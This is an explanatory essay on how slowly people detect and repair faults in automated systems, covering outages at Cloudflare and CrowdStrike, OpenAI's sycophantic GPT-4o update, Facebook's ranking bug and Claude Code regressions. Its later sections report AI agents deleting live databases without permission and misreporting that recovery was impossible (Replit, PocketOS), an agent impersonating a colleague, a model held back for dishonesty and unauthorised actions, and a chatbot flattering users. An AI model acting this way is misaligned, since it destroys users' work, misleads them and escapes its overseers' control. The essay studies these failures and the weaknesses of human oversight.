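Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request to a website comes from a person or a bot. The model uses a list of features, which are traits of a request that help tell the two apart. Every five minutes, Cloudflare generates a new file of these features from its database and distributes it across its network worldwide.

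Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage of 18 November to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change let users see details of some underlying tables they already had access to. The query that built the feature file didn't specify a database, so it began returning duplicate entries from those tables.

The traffic software set aside memory in advance for at most 200 features and normally used about 60. The faulty file contained more than 200, over three times the usual number. Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size, which would suggest only about 120 features. When the new version of the traffic software hit the limit, it crashed and visitors saw error pages.

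An older version of the software, which still served some customers, kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that used the scores to block bots therefore turned away real people, while those that ignored the scores worked normally. This error was harder to see but did less damage, and Cloudflare later used the older version as a temporary substitute for some services.

Knight Capital's account limit had triggered no action. Cloudflare's limit took effect, but it stopped the traffic software instead of rejecting the file. The software could have kept using the previous file, which was only five minutes old.

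The service came and went because Cloudflare was updating its database cluster gradually. When the query ran on an updated part of the cluster, it produced a bad file, and the network recovered only when a later run on a part not yet updated produced a good one. Once the whole cluster had been updated, every new file was bad and the failures became continuous.

The database change was therefore rolled out in stages, but this didn't limit the damage, because the resulting file went to the whole network at once. The staging also made diagnosis harder. When half the cluster had been updated, an engineer who tried a useless remedy had a 50% chance that the next file would restore service anyway.

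Staff at first suspected an attack that floods a network with traffic from many computers. The fault had cleared up by itself and then returned, which internal faults rarely do, and there had recently been a series of very large attacks of this kind. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate systems, also failed at about the same time, leading some staff to think that someone was attacking both.

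### Where Cloudflare's three hours went

An automated test detected the problem quickly, but finding the cause took over two hours.

| Step | Time (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Customer errors begin; an automated test detects them | 11:28–11:31 | 3 minutes |
| Staff look for the cause and become confident that it is the file | 11:31–13:37 | 126 minutes |
| They prepare and test an earlier file, and stop the creation of new ones | 13:37–14:24 | 47 minutes |
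| They send the earlier file to the whole network | 14:24–14:30 | 6 minutes |
| They restart the remaining services | 14:30–17:06 | 156 minutes |

Cloudflare's account also gives 11:20 as the start of the failures, which would mean detection took 11 minutes. The later time agrees better with *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) by ThousandEyes, which monitors internet services from outside. It found that services began failing at about 11:30.

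Cloudflare staff first looked for the cause in the wrong place because the first clear symptom was slow responses from Workers KV, a storage service that other Cloudflare products depend on. They tried to help it by redirecting traffic and limiting some accounts. At 13:05 they made Workers KV and Access, a login service, bypass the new traffic software, which reduced the damage before anyone was sure of the cause.

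After identifying the file, Cloudflare took another 47 minutes to get ready to replace it. Part of that delay was reasonable, because a second faulty file would have made matters worse. Websites can load without bot scoring, so a tested way to switch it off could have restored service sooner.

Unlike CrowdStrike's customers, Cloudflare could correct its machines remotely, because the fault had stopped the software that handled traffic but not the system that sent files to it. Once staff had the right file, distributing it took six minutes. A second disruption followed when customers rushed to log in to Cloudflare's control panel. The backlog and repeated attempts slowed the panel from 14:40 until 15:30, when staff added capacity.

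### How often people have to step in

In both outages, automatic systems spread the fault and people had to stop it. Courtney Nash, who runs the VOID, a collection of public reports on software failures, found in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (2024) that people had to intervene to resolve 75% of 189 incidents involving automation.

Nash searched more than 10,000 reports for terms such as "automated", "load balancer", "self-healing" and "retry storm", in which programs overload a service by repeating failed requests. The search found 459. She then classified automation's role in each, such as detecting the problem, contributing to it, helping to solve it or hindering the solution. This left 189 reports. Automation often had more than one role. At Cloudflare, for example, it detected the errors within minutes, distributed the faulty file, and slowed responses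 further because debugging tools used so much processing power.

The 75% figure probably overstates how often automated systems need human intervention. The study drew on public incident reports, and companies seldom publish a report when software restarts a failed server before customers notice. Incidents long or embarrassing enough to explain in public are more likely to have needed people to fix them. The search also missed reports that described automation in other words, and some reports may have left out what staff did.

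The study gives good reason to doubt that automation has removed the need for skilled staff. Nash also cites Bainbridge's work on industrial operators to support this point. However, the study does not measure how long people took or whether better automation could have replaced them.

### How a staged rollout limits the damage

In a staged rollout, a company first sends an update to a small group of machines, which engineers often call the canary group, after the birds miners once used to detect poisonous gas. If those machines fail, the company stops the rollout and restores the earlier version.

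If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of 8.5 million computers, then 10%, then all of them, the number of crashes would have depended on how long each stage lasted. This assumes that each stage reached its computers at once, that every computer crashed on receiving the file, and that staff still needed 78 minutes to notice and stop it.

| Wait after each stage | Stage reached after 78 minutes | Computers that crash |
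|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1% | 85,000 |
| 1 hour | 10% | 850,000 |
| 30 minutes | 100% | 8.5 million |

With 30-minute waits, the stages would protect nobody, because the last one would begin after an hour. A wait helps only if it is longer than the time needed to detect the fault and halt the rollout.

A faulty update can also be harder to detect when it goes to only a small group of computers. The number of sensors connected to CrowdStrike normally varies by about 1% from week to week. If every computer in a 1% group crashed, the total would fall by 1%, which could look like normal variation. The loss would be obvious only if the company monitored that group separately.

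Rare faults need larger groups. If a fault affects a share *q* of computers at random, the chance that a group of *n* computers shows no sign of it is:

chance of missing the fault = (1 − *q*)^*n*

A fault that affects one computer in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of being missed in a trial group of 1,000, and about a 5% chance in a group of 30,000. The group should also resemble the rest of the computers that will receive the update. A trial on CrowdStrike's office computers might never reveal a fault that affects only hospital equipment. Faulty updates to AI models can be even harder to catch, because a model that gives worse answers keeps running.

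### What waiting costs

The main drawback of a staged rollout is that most computers get the update later. If each stage lasts two hours, 9% of computers wait two hours and 90% wait four, so the average wait is 3.78 hours. For 8.5 million computers, that adds up to about 32 million computer-hours without the update.

We can use invented numbers to compare the harm from this delay with its benefit. Suppose attackers break into one unprotected computer in a million each hour, and each break-in does as much harm as 1,000 crashes. The delay then leads to about 32 break-ins, equivalent to 32,000 crashes. If the update is faulty, stopping it at the first stage prevents about 8.4 million crashes. Waiting is worthwhile if more than about one update in 260 would otherwise crash every computer.

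That would be a terrible record for a software company, so two-hour stages could be too slow during an active attack. With ten-minute stages, the delay does a twelfth as much harm, and waiting is worthwhile if more than about one update in 3,100 would crash the fleet. But ten minutes is enough only if an automatic monitor can stop the rollout in that time. Faster detection therefore reduces both crashes and the delay customers must accept for protection.

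CrowdStrike says it sends updates quickly because attacks have become much faster. That is a good reason to rush an update that blocks an attack already under way, but it hardly applies to the file of 19 July, which CrowdStrike designed to collect data on possible new attack methods. Delaying that file by several hours would probably have done little harm. The company could have kept its fastest route for emergencies and sent this file more slowly.

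Cloudflare has less time to wait, because it produces a new feature file every five minutes. With two one-hour waits, most of its network would always be using a file at least two hours old. But the new traffic software failed as soon as the file exceeded the limit, so a trial of a minute or two on a few machines would probably have revealed the problem. Checking the number of features before distribution would have taken even less time. A file that has more than tripled in size since the previous version deserves a closer look, whatever caused the change.

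Releasing an update in stages also means running two versions at once, which can confuse staff, as Cloudflare's partly updated database did. Even in the best case above, the 85,000 computers that get the update first would still crash, so a company should choose early groups whose owners have agreed to the risk and can cope with a failure.

### What the companies changed

CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch. Its software now checks the number of fields when engineers build the sensor, and again when the sensor reads a pattern file. The company now tests every field with something other than a wildcard, and tests each new set of patterns before release. It also releases these files in stages, with a waiting period after each, and has hired two outside companies to review its code.

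Customers can now choose when and where the pattern files arrive. For example, a hospital could send them to its office computers first and its ward computers a day later. This gives customers protection that doesn't depend on CrowdStrike's own tests, but delaying every file also delays the urgent ones.

Microsoft met security companies in September 2024 to discuss shared methods for safe releases. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) said they all had a responsibility to share information about how their products handle updates and disruptions. CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors* reports that companies in Microsoft's programme for security vendors must now also commit to testing how they respond to incidents. These tests could shorten the response to the next fault, but repairs will still be slow if the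 fault stops computers from connecting to a network.

After its outage, Cloudflare said it would check its own configuration files as strictly as files from customers, add more switches that can turn off a feature across the whole network, prevent error reports from using up processing power, and review how each part of its traffic software behaves when something goes wrong. The stricter checks address the cause most directly, since Cloudflare's software had treated the feature file as safe because Cloudflare had made it. The network-wide switches should shorten the response to future faults, but they act on every machine at once, so a mistake in using one could also cause an outage.

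The list did not include staged releases of the feature file. Better checks may be enough for a file that changes every five minutes, but checks like CrowdStrike's validator catch only the kinds of error that engineers have thought of.

ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage November 18 2025* notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025. It came 17 days after the first, when some of the promised work may still have been unfinished, so it is weak evidence of how well the completed changes work. CrowdStrike's staged releases are also hard to judge from outside, because customers may never hear about a faulty file that is stopped after failing in the first group.

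## A change to one chatbot that reached hundreds of millions of people

The crashes caused by CrowdStrike's file were obvious at once, but people may not notice when an AI model starts giving worse answers, and some may even prefer them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed doubtful ideas. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

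Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as pursuing human approval, often through flattery or agreement, without really improving the answers. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives the example of a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told by ChatGPT that it had potential. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* describes a more worrying screenshot, in which ChatGPT appeared to tell a user it was proud of them for deciding to stop taking their medication.

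### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the fullest timetable. Willison (2025), a software developer, compared the account to a good report on a service outage. The table adds details from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Live Science, Fortune and Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*.

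| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Before release | Some expert testers at OpenAI say the model feels slightly off |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | OpenAI completes the rollout; users soon begin to complain |
| Sunday 27 April | Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledges the problem; OpenAI decides to withdraw the update and changes the system prompt late that night |
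| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins to restore an earlier version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the earlier version by the afternoon, and all users by late that day |

OpenAI took about two days after completing the rollout to conclude that the update was a mistake, and about two more to remove it. It had a quick partial remedy in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation, which it could change without retraining or replacing the model. Restoring the earlier model took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. This caution was reasonable, since Knight Capital had made its own fault worse by restoring old code in a hurry.

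But the March version that OpenAI went back to also flattered people. Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than the one before. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date it to 27 March, so users had been exposed to a milder form of the fault for a month before Altman acknowledged it. The March version stayed in use until August, when OpenAI made a less flattering model, GPT-5, the default.

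Earlier signs had appeared in March, when Altman and other executives received a run of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

### How training came to favour flattery

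OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In its second account, OpenAI says it believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The changes included better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, which can make sycophancy worse.

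Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. An invented example shows how harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose training scores each answer as follows:

score = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × user approval

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the overall score is an average with weight *w* on approval and 1 − *w* on quality, the honest answer leads by 0.3 − 0.6*w*. If *w* starts at zero and three changes each add 0.2 to it, the first cuts the lead to 0.18 and the second to 0.06. The third puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.06, and training begins to favour it. A test of any one change alone would still have found the honest answer ahead by 0.18.

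OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The newspaper reported that staff who examined the update also concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, which supports the explanation. Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes an experiment that removed one signal at a time, so how much each signal contributed is unknown.

### What the tests measured

Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users but also covered questions about suicide and health. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged it and its rival Anthropic had already developed a test for it in 2022.

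OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. It looked at thumbs-up ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

The ratings were weak evidence of quality because OpenAI had trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A good result showed that training had made people press thumbs-up more often, which could mean better answers or more flattery. How often people returned was a more independent measure, but people may also come back to a chatbot because it praises them. The trial worked like the first step of a staged rollout, and the update passed because OpenAI was measuring the wrong thing.

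A team called Model Behavior, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried the new version by hand and thought it was too eager to prolong conversations and too extravagant in validating users. Three employees said the team set up an internal chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, saying that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never entered the formal review. Either way, managers gave more weight to the good numbers than to the testers' impressions, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

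### Why the error was hard to see

The fault was how often ChatGPT praised ideas that didn't deserve it. A single flattering reply is not obviously a mistake, since some business plans deserve praise and an anxious person may need encouragement. Someone has to compare many replies to detect the problem, and users see only their own conversations. If testers gave both versions 200 deliberately bad business plans, and the old one praised 20 while the new one praised 60, the change would be clear even though each reply sounded friendly and sensible.

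People on social media made a rough version of this comparison by posting their conversations, which let readers see ChatGPT calling one stranger after another a genius. Jokes such as the cereal cafe also helped, because praise for a plainly bad idea is easy to recognise as wrong. The April update probably came to light within days because it exaggerated so much, while the March version, which was subtler, lasted far longer.

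### How many replies the update affected

ChatGPT answers in seconds, but OpenAI needed days to withdraw the update. It also had no way to recall advice that people had already read. Restoring the earlier model changed only later replies, and neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions contacting people who might have acted on the earlier ones. A rough estimate of exposure is:

worse replies = weekly users × replies per user per day × days × share of replies made worse

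The figure of 500 million weekly users comes from OpenAI. The other inputs below are assumptions. A reply counts as worse only if the update changed its advice on something that mattered to the user. The three-day case ends when OpenAI introduced the new system prompt, and the five-day case runs from the start of the rollout until late Tuesday.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies per weekly user per day | 1 | 2 | 4 |
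| Days | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Total replies | 1.5 billion | 4 billion | 10 billion |
| Share made worse | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Worse replies | 1.5 million | 40 million | 500 million |

The high estimate is more than 300 times the low one, mainly because nobody has published the share of replies that got worse. All three estimates are somewhat too high even if their assumptions are right, because the update did not reach everyone at once and some subscribers used other models. Under the middle estimate's assumptions, each day of delay added 10 million worse replies.

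The harm per reply is unknown, so these figures do not measure harm. Most of the flattery probably only annoyed people or pleased them briefly, but a reply that encourages someone to stop taking medication could be disastrous. If one in a million of the worse replies caused serious harm, the middle estimate would give 40 cases among four billion replies, and OpenAI would have had little chance of finding them.

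Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters do not link these cases to the April update, and some of the people may have become ill anyway. The cases are a reason to take the risk seriously, but they aren't enough to calculate the missing figure for harm per reply.

### Facebook's ranking fault

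An older case shows how long such an error can last when users can't compare what they see. Facebook's software orders the posts in each person's News Feed and demotes some of them, such as those from accounts that repeatedly share claims the company's outside fact-checkers have found false. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) revealed from a leaked internal report that a fault had stopped some of these demotions.

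The fault entered the software in 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021, when engineers saw a surge of misinformation. They could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. The article gives the duration as six months, although its dates imply about five. Engineers noticed the effects fairly quickly once they appeared, so most of the delay came from finding the cause. The problem was harder to trace because it came and went, as in Cloudflare's outage.

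According to the internal report, the fault exposed as much as half of all News Feed views to possible "integrity risks", and views of posts from repeat offenders rose by up to 30%. Facebook's software also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. Meta, Facebook's owner, confirmed the fault, but a spokesman said it had no meaningful long-term effect. He said the company had detected inconsistencies on five occasions, with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics". The fault did not affect posts that broke the rules badly enough to be deleted.

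Both descriptions could be accurate. If posts from repeat offenders normally made up 1% of views, a 30% increase would raise their share to only 1.3%. That is a small change in the feed as a whole, but at Facebook's size it could still mean a great many extra views of false claims. And if half of all views were at risk, that doesn't mean half of all posts were harmful. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without the company's data.

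User behaviour was a poor warning here too. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come closer to breaking the rules, even when they later say they dislike them. A failure to demote such posts could therefore make the feed look more successful. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, took the episode as evidence that the company had outgrown its managers' control. One fault can't show that much, but it was journalists who told the public about the fault.

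### What OpenAI changed

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as invented facts, deception and an unsuitable personality as possible reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user trials looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. Announcements could help people detect problems sooner, because those who know a model has just changed are more likely to connect odd replies with the change.

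OpenAI withdrew another update in June 2025, less than a week after releasing it. According to its release notes, automated monitoring had found that a new version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, was producing more flagged content. Automatic detection can therefore work when software can recognise the problem in individual replies, though flattery would probably not have raised the same flags.

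The clearest case of a model's behaviour blocking its release came in September 2026. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes acted without permission. But OpenAI was under heavy public pressure over security incidents at the time and had little reason to think users would enjoy those faults, so the decision is weak evidence of what it would do about another version that users rated highly.

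When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, a petition to keep it attracted more than 20,000 signatures, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* reports that OpenAI said only about 0.1% of users still chose the model. By March, other users had the opposite complaint. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* describes people who wanted information and resented being told to "take a breath", and OpenAI adjusted the tone again.

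On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for ChatGPT's free users, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on a set of difficult health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100.

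OpenAI disclosed these results in a safety document published the same day, much more than it disclosed in April 2025. But its announcement included no comparison showing that flattery had decreased, so readers could see that accuracy had suffered but couldn't judge the benefit.

### Faults that took weeks to trace in 2026

Companies are sometimes slow to correct even errors that users dislike. In January 2026 OpenAI accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 reasoned on its "Extended" setting, and restored it 25 days later. That spring, Anthropic reversed three changes that had made its programming agent, Claude Code, perform worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates.

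| Change | Effect | In place |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten waits | Users found the agent less intelligent | 4 March to 7 April (34 days) |
| Deleting old reasoning after an hour without activity | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the agent lost track of why it had made earlier choices | 26 March to 10 April (15 days) |
| An instruction to write shorter replies | Performance fell by 3% on one test | 16 to 20 April (4 days) |

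The first change was a deliberate compromise, which Anthropic explained to users inside the product. Users could choose more reasoning, but most kept the default. The second was an ordinary programming mistake that had passed human and automated reviews. The third had passed several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic found the drop in performance only when it ran a wider set of tests.

Users began complaining soon after the first change, and Anthropic started to investigate in early March. At first it could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the reported symptoms varied widely with when people used the agent and which features they relied on. Anthropic's staff could not reproduce the problems, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the bug. They took more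 than a week to find its cause.

People disliked the results of these changes, yet the first of them lasted about seven times as long as the GPT-4o update. The fault may have been harder to recognize. A screenshot could show ChatGPT praising an absurd idea, but a programmer whose agent forgets an earlier decision may blame a hard task or a badly worded request. Anthropic said that users made the fixes possible by posting specific examples that its engineers could reproduce.

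Anthropic reset subscribers' usage limits on 23 April as compensation, but programmers still had to find and correct any bad code the agent had already written. The company also said that more of its staff would use the public version, and that it would gradually release changes that might reduce quality, with a waiting period. A wait of a day or two would probably not have exposed the deletion bug, which affected only sessions left idle for over an hour and took engineers more than a week to trace.

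## AI agents that act faster than their users can review

A chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only when somebody acts on it, but an AI agent acts on its own answers. It can edit files, run commands, send messages and change databases, often before the user has read its first step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model inside software that repeats three steps. The model plans what to do next, the software carries out the plan with the tools it has, and the model reads the result before planning again. The software can stop for a person's approval at chosen points, or run without stopping.

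Because of this loop, one instruction can produce hundreds of actions. An agent told to fix a failing test might list the project's files, read six of them, edit two, run the test, read the new error and start again. If each action takes five seconds, the agent completes 240 in 20 minutes. A user who needs 30 seconds to understand each action would take two hours to check them all.

Only a few of an agent's many actions may matter. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It took 98 actions in 22 minutes, and only two changed anything outside the agent. A reviewer would have had to spot the renamed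 account and the misdirected message among the rest.

### Replit's agent, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software company founders. In July 2025 he was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose service lets people create software by describing what they want. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database. According to SaaStr, the database held records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

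Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. He says he gave the same warning eleven times in capital letters. He later connected the warnings with the freeze, but in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), the remark follows a complaint that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people, so the warnings may have been about the fictional people instead.

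Nothing in the system enforced Lemkin's instructions. Replit used a single database for both development and live data, so an agent with access to one had access to the other. Lemkin had assumed they were separate.

Lemkin seems to have discovered the loss when he returned to the project, because he posted angrily about the possibility that Replit had deleted the database since his last session. He therefore had no chance to interrupt. The only indication of how long the deletion took is the agent's own phrase "in seconds", which Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company's Entire Database and Lies About it* repeated. The Stack points out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

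More importantly, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the database because every version was gone. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and by 19 July it had worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that was still there. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself, while an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Both can be true, since he used Replit's tool.

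Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, which directly addresses the cause. It also gave the agent access to the company's instructions on backups and announced a mode in which users can discuss plans without letting the agent change anything. Lemkin welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. The agent had broken the freeze again on 20 July, seconds after he posted that tools like Replit could not enforce a freeze.

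### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental businesses. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of its system used for testing. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

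The agent found that a login credential did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion required a token, which works as a password for programs, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also allowed every other operation, including deletion. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and Railway's system did not require confirmation.

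| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April, afternoon | One command deletes the live database in 9 seconds |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive on X |
| Saturday 25 April | Rental customers arrive to collect cars; businesses have no record of their bookings |
| More than 30 hours after the deletion | Railway still cannot tell Crane whether it can recover the data |
| Monday 27 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data |

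Crane noticed and reported the deletion very quickly, but by then it had long since finished. He restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The repair took about three days, nearly 30,000 times as long as the deletion.

The backups had seemed to disappear too, because Railway stored them with the volume. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, and that the company also keeps off-site copies for disasters. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the data apparently came back in full.

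Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane says they could not. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, limited to one project or even one environment, but concedes that Railway's design steered people towards the broadest. A token for managing the live system's web addresses has to work in the live environment, so even one limited to that environment might have been able to delete the live database, unless Railway could also limit it to particular operations.

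Railway already gave customers who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but a deletion command sent by a program took effect at once. The support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) shows that a Railway employee had explained this difference to another customer, who lost a volume on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to programs only after Crane's post attracted wide attention.

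When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane calls this explanation a confession. It is weak evidence of the cause, because the model wrote it afterwards and, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, the reasons a model gives may not be what drove its actions. The command itself, which both Crane and Railway published, is much better evidence.

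*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, made the same kind of mistake in July 2026, taking a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

Crane knew within minutes which agent was responsible, but identification took longer after an intrusion in July 2026 into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research group METR counted about 700 OpenAI agents that took part, and OpenAI identified them nine days after the intrusion began.

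### More code than one person can read

Agents also produce ordinary work faster than people can check it. Jarred Sumner, the programmer who created Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, used agents to port 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day, with one engineer supervising. If a line contains five words and a person reads code as fast as ordinary prose, reading it once would take about 187 hours, or 17 hours a day for the whole 11 days. Careful review at 400 lines an hour would take 33 working weeks.

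The engineer in charge of such a project has to rely mostly on automatic tests. These work well for a port, because the old program shows what the new one should do, and engineers can run both on the same inputs and compare the results. But the comparison covers only the inputs engineers thought to try, and a completely new program has no earlier version to compare with.

He and colleagues studied a larger group, 802 developers whose output doubled while their merge and revert rates stayed flat. The merge rate is the share of proposed changes that a project accepts, and the revert rate is the share of accepted changes that someone later undoes. If agents had filled projects with obviously broken code, at least one of these rates should have changed, so the result is evidence against the most pessimistic predictions.

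A flat rate on twice the output still means twice as many reverted changes. It also doesn't show that the share of faulty changes stayed the same, because people revert only the faults they find. In this invented example, the code gets worse and reviewers find a smaller share of the faults, but the revert rate does not move:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes a week | 1,000 | 2,000 |
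| Share that are faulty | 5% | 8% |
| Faulty changes | 50 | 160 |
| Share of faults that somebody finds and reverts | 40% | 25% |
| Reverted changes | 20 | 40 |
| Revert rate | 2% | 2% |
| Faults still in the code | 30 | 120 |

Developers also fix many faults with another change instead of a revert, and some faults take years to appear. A flat merge rate is equally hard to interpret, because reviewers who accept the same share of twice as many changes may be seeing equally good work or giving each change half the attention.

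Some of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals would help distinguish these possibilities. A company could record how long reviews last, since shorter reviews with an unchanged approval rate suggest people are paying less attention. It could also plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many of them reviewers catch. This would provide the figure missing from the revert rate, though staff may reasonably object if managers use the results to judge their performance.

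### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Reviewers may also get worse at the job as their skills fade and approval becomes a habit. Mitchell and colleagues add that training could reinforce this decline. If a company trains later agents on users' hasty approvals, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and reviewers will have even less reason to look closely.

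The evidence on reviewers is better than the evidence for this training loop. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. This shows that skilled people take shortcuts with agents, but not that their skills have declined. They also cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That may mean only that the essays took less effort, and writing an essay is very different from supervising an agent. The training loop is plausible, but they present it only as a possibility and give no data from any company that has measured it.

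Sceptics reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine gives people pages to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise steps in a plan that is already under way. That explains why reviewing an agent's work is harder, but people do learn hard tasks. To find out whether they learn this one, researchers would need to follow the same reviewers for months, plant errors in the agents' work, and compare the reviewers' results with those of similar people who still do the work themselves.

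Most deployed agents may also be more closely supervised than this argument suggests. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues found that 68% of 86 deployed systems run at most ten steps before a person intervenes. A person can follow ten steps, and is less likely to lose track of the agent's work when intervening that often. Companies appear to have recognised the problem and limited their agents accordingly.

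The figure is less reassuring about agents' actions as a whole, because it counts systems rather than steps. Suppose 58 systems take ten steps per task and the other 28 take 200. If all of them handle equally many tasks, the 28 long-running systems take about 91% of the steps. Stopping every ten steps also produces more of the requests that people learn to approve without reading. A short run can still do great damage, as when the PocketOS agent deleted the database with one command.

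### Deliberate pauses

One remedy is to slow the agent down when a person should think. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (2019), Park, Barber and colleagues found that people were better at judging the accuracy of an algorithm's advice when it took longer to arrive. The wait may help because it gives people time to form their own view before they see the answer.

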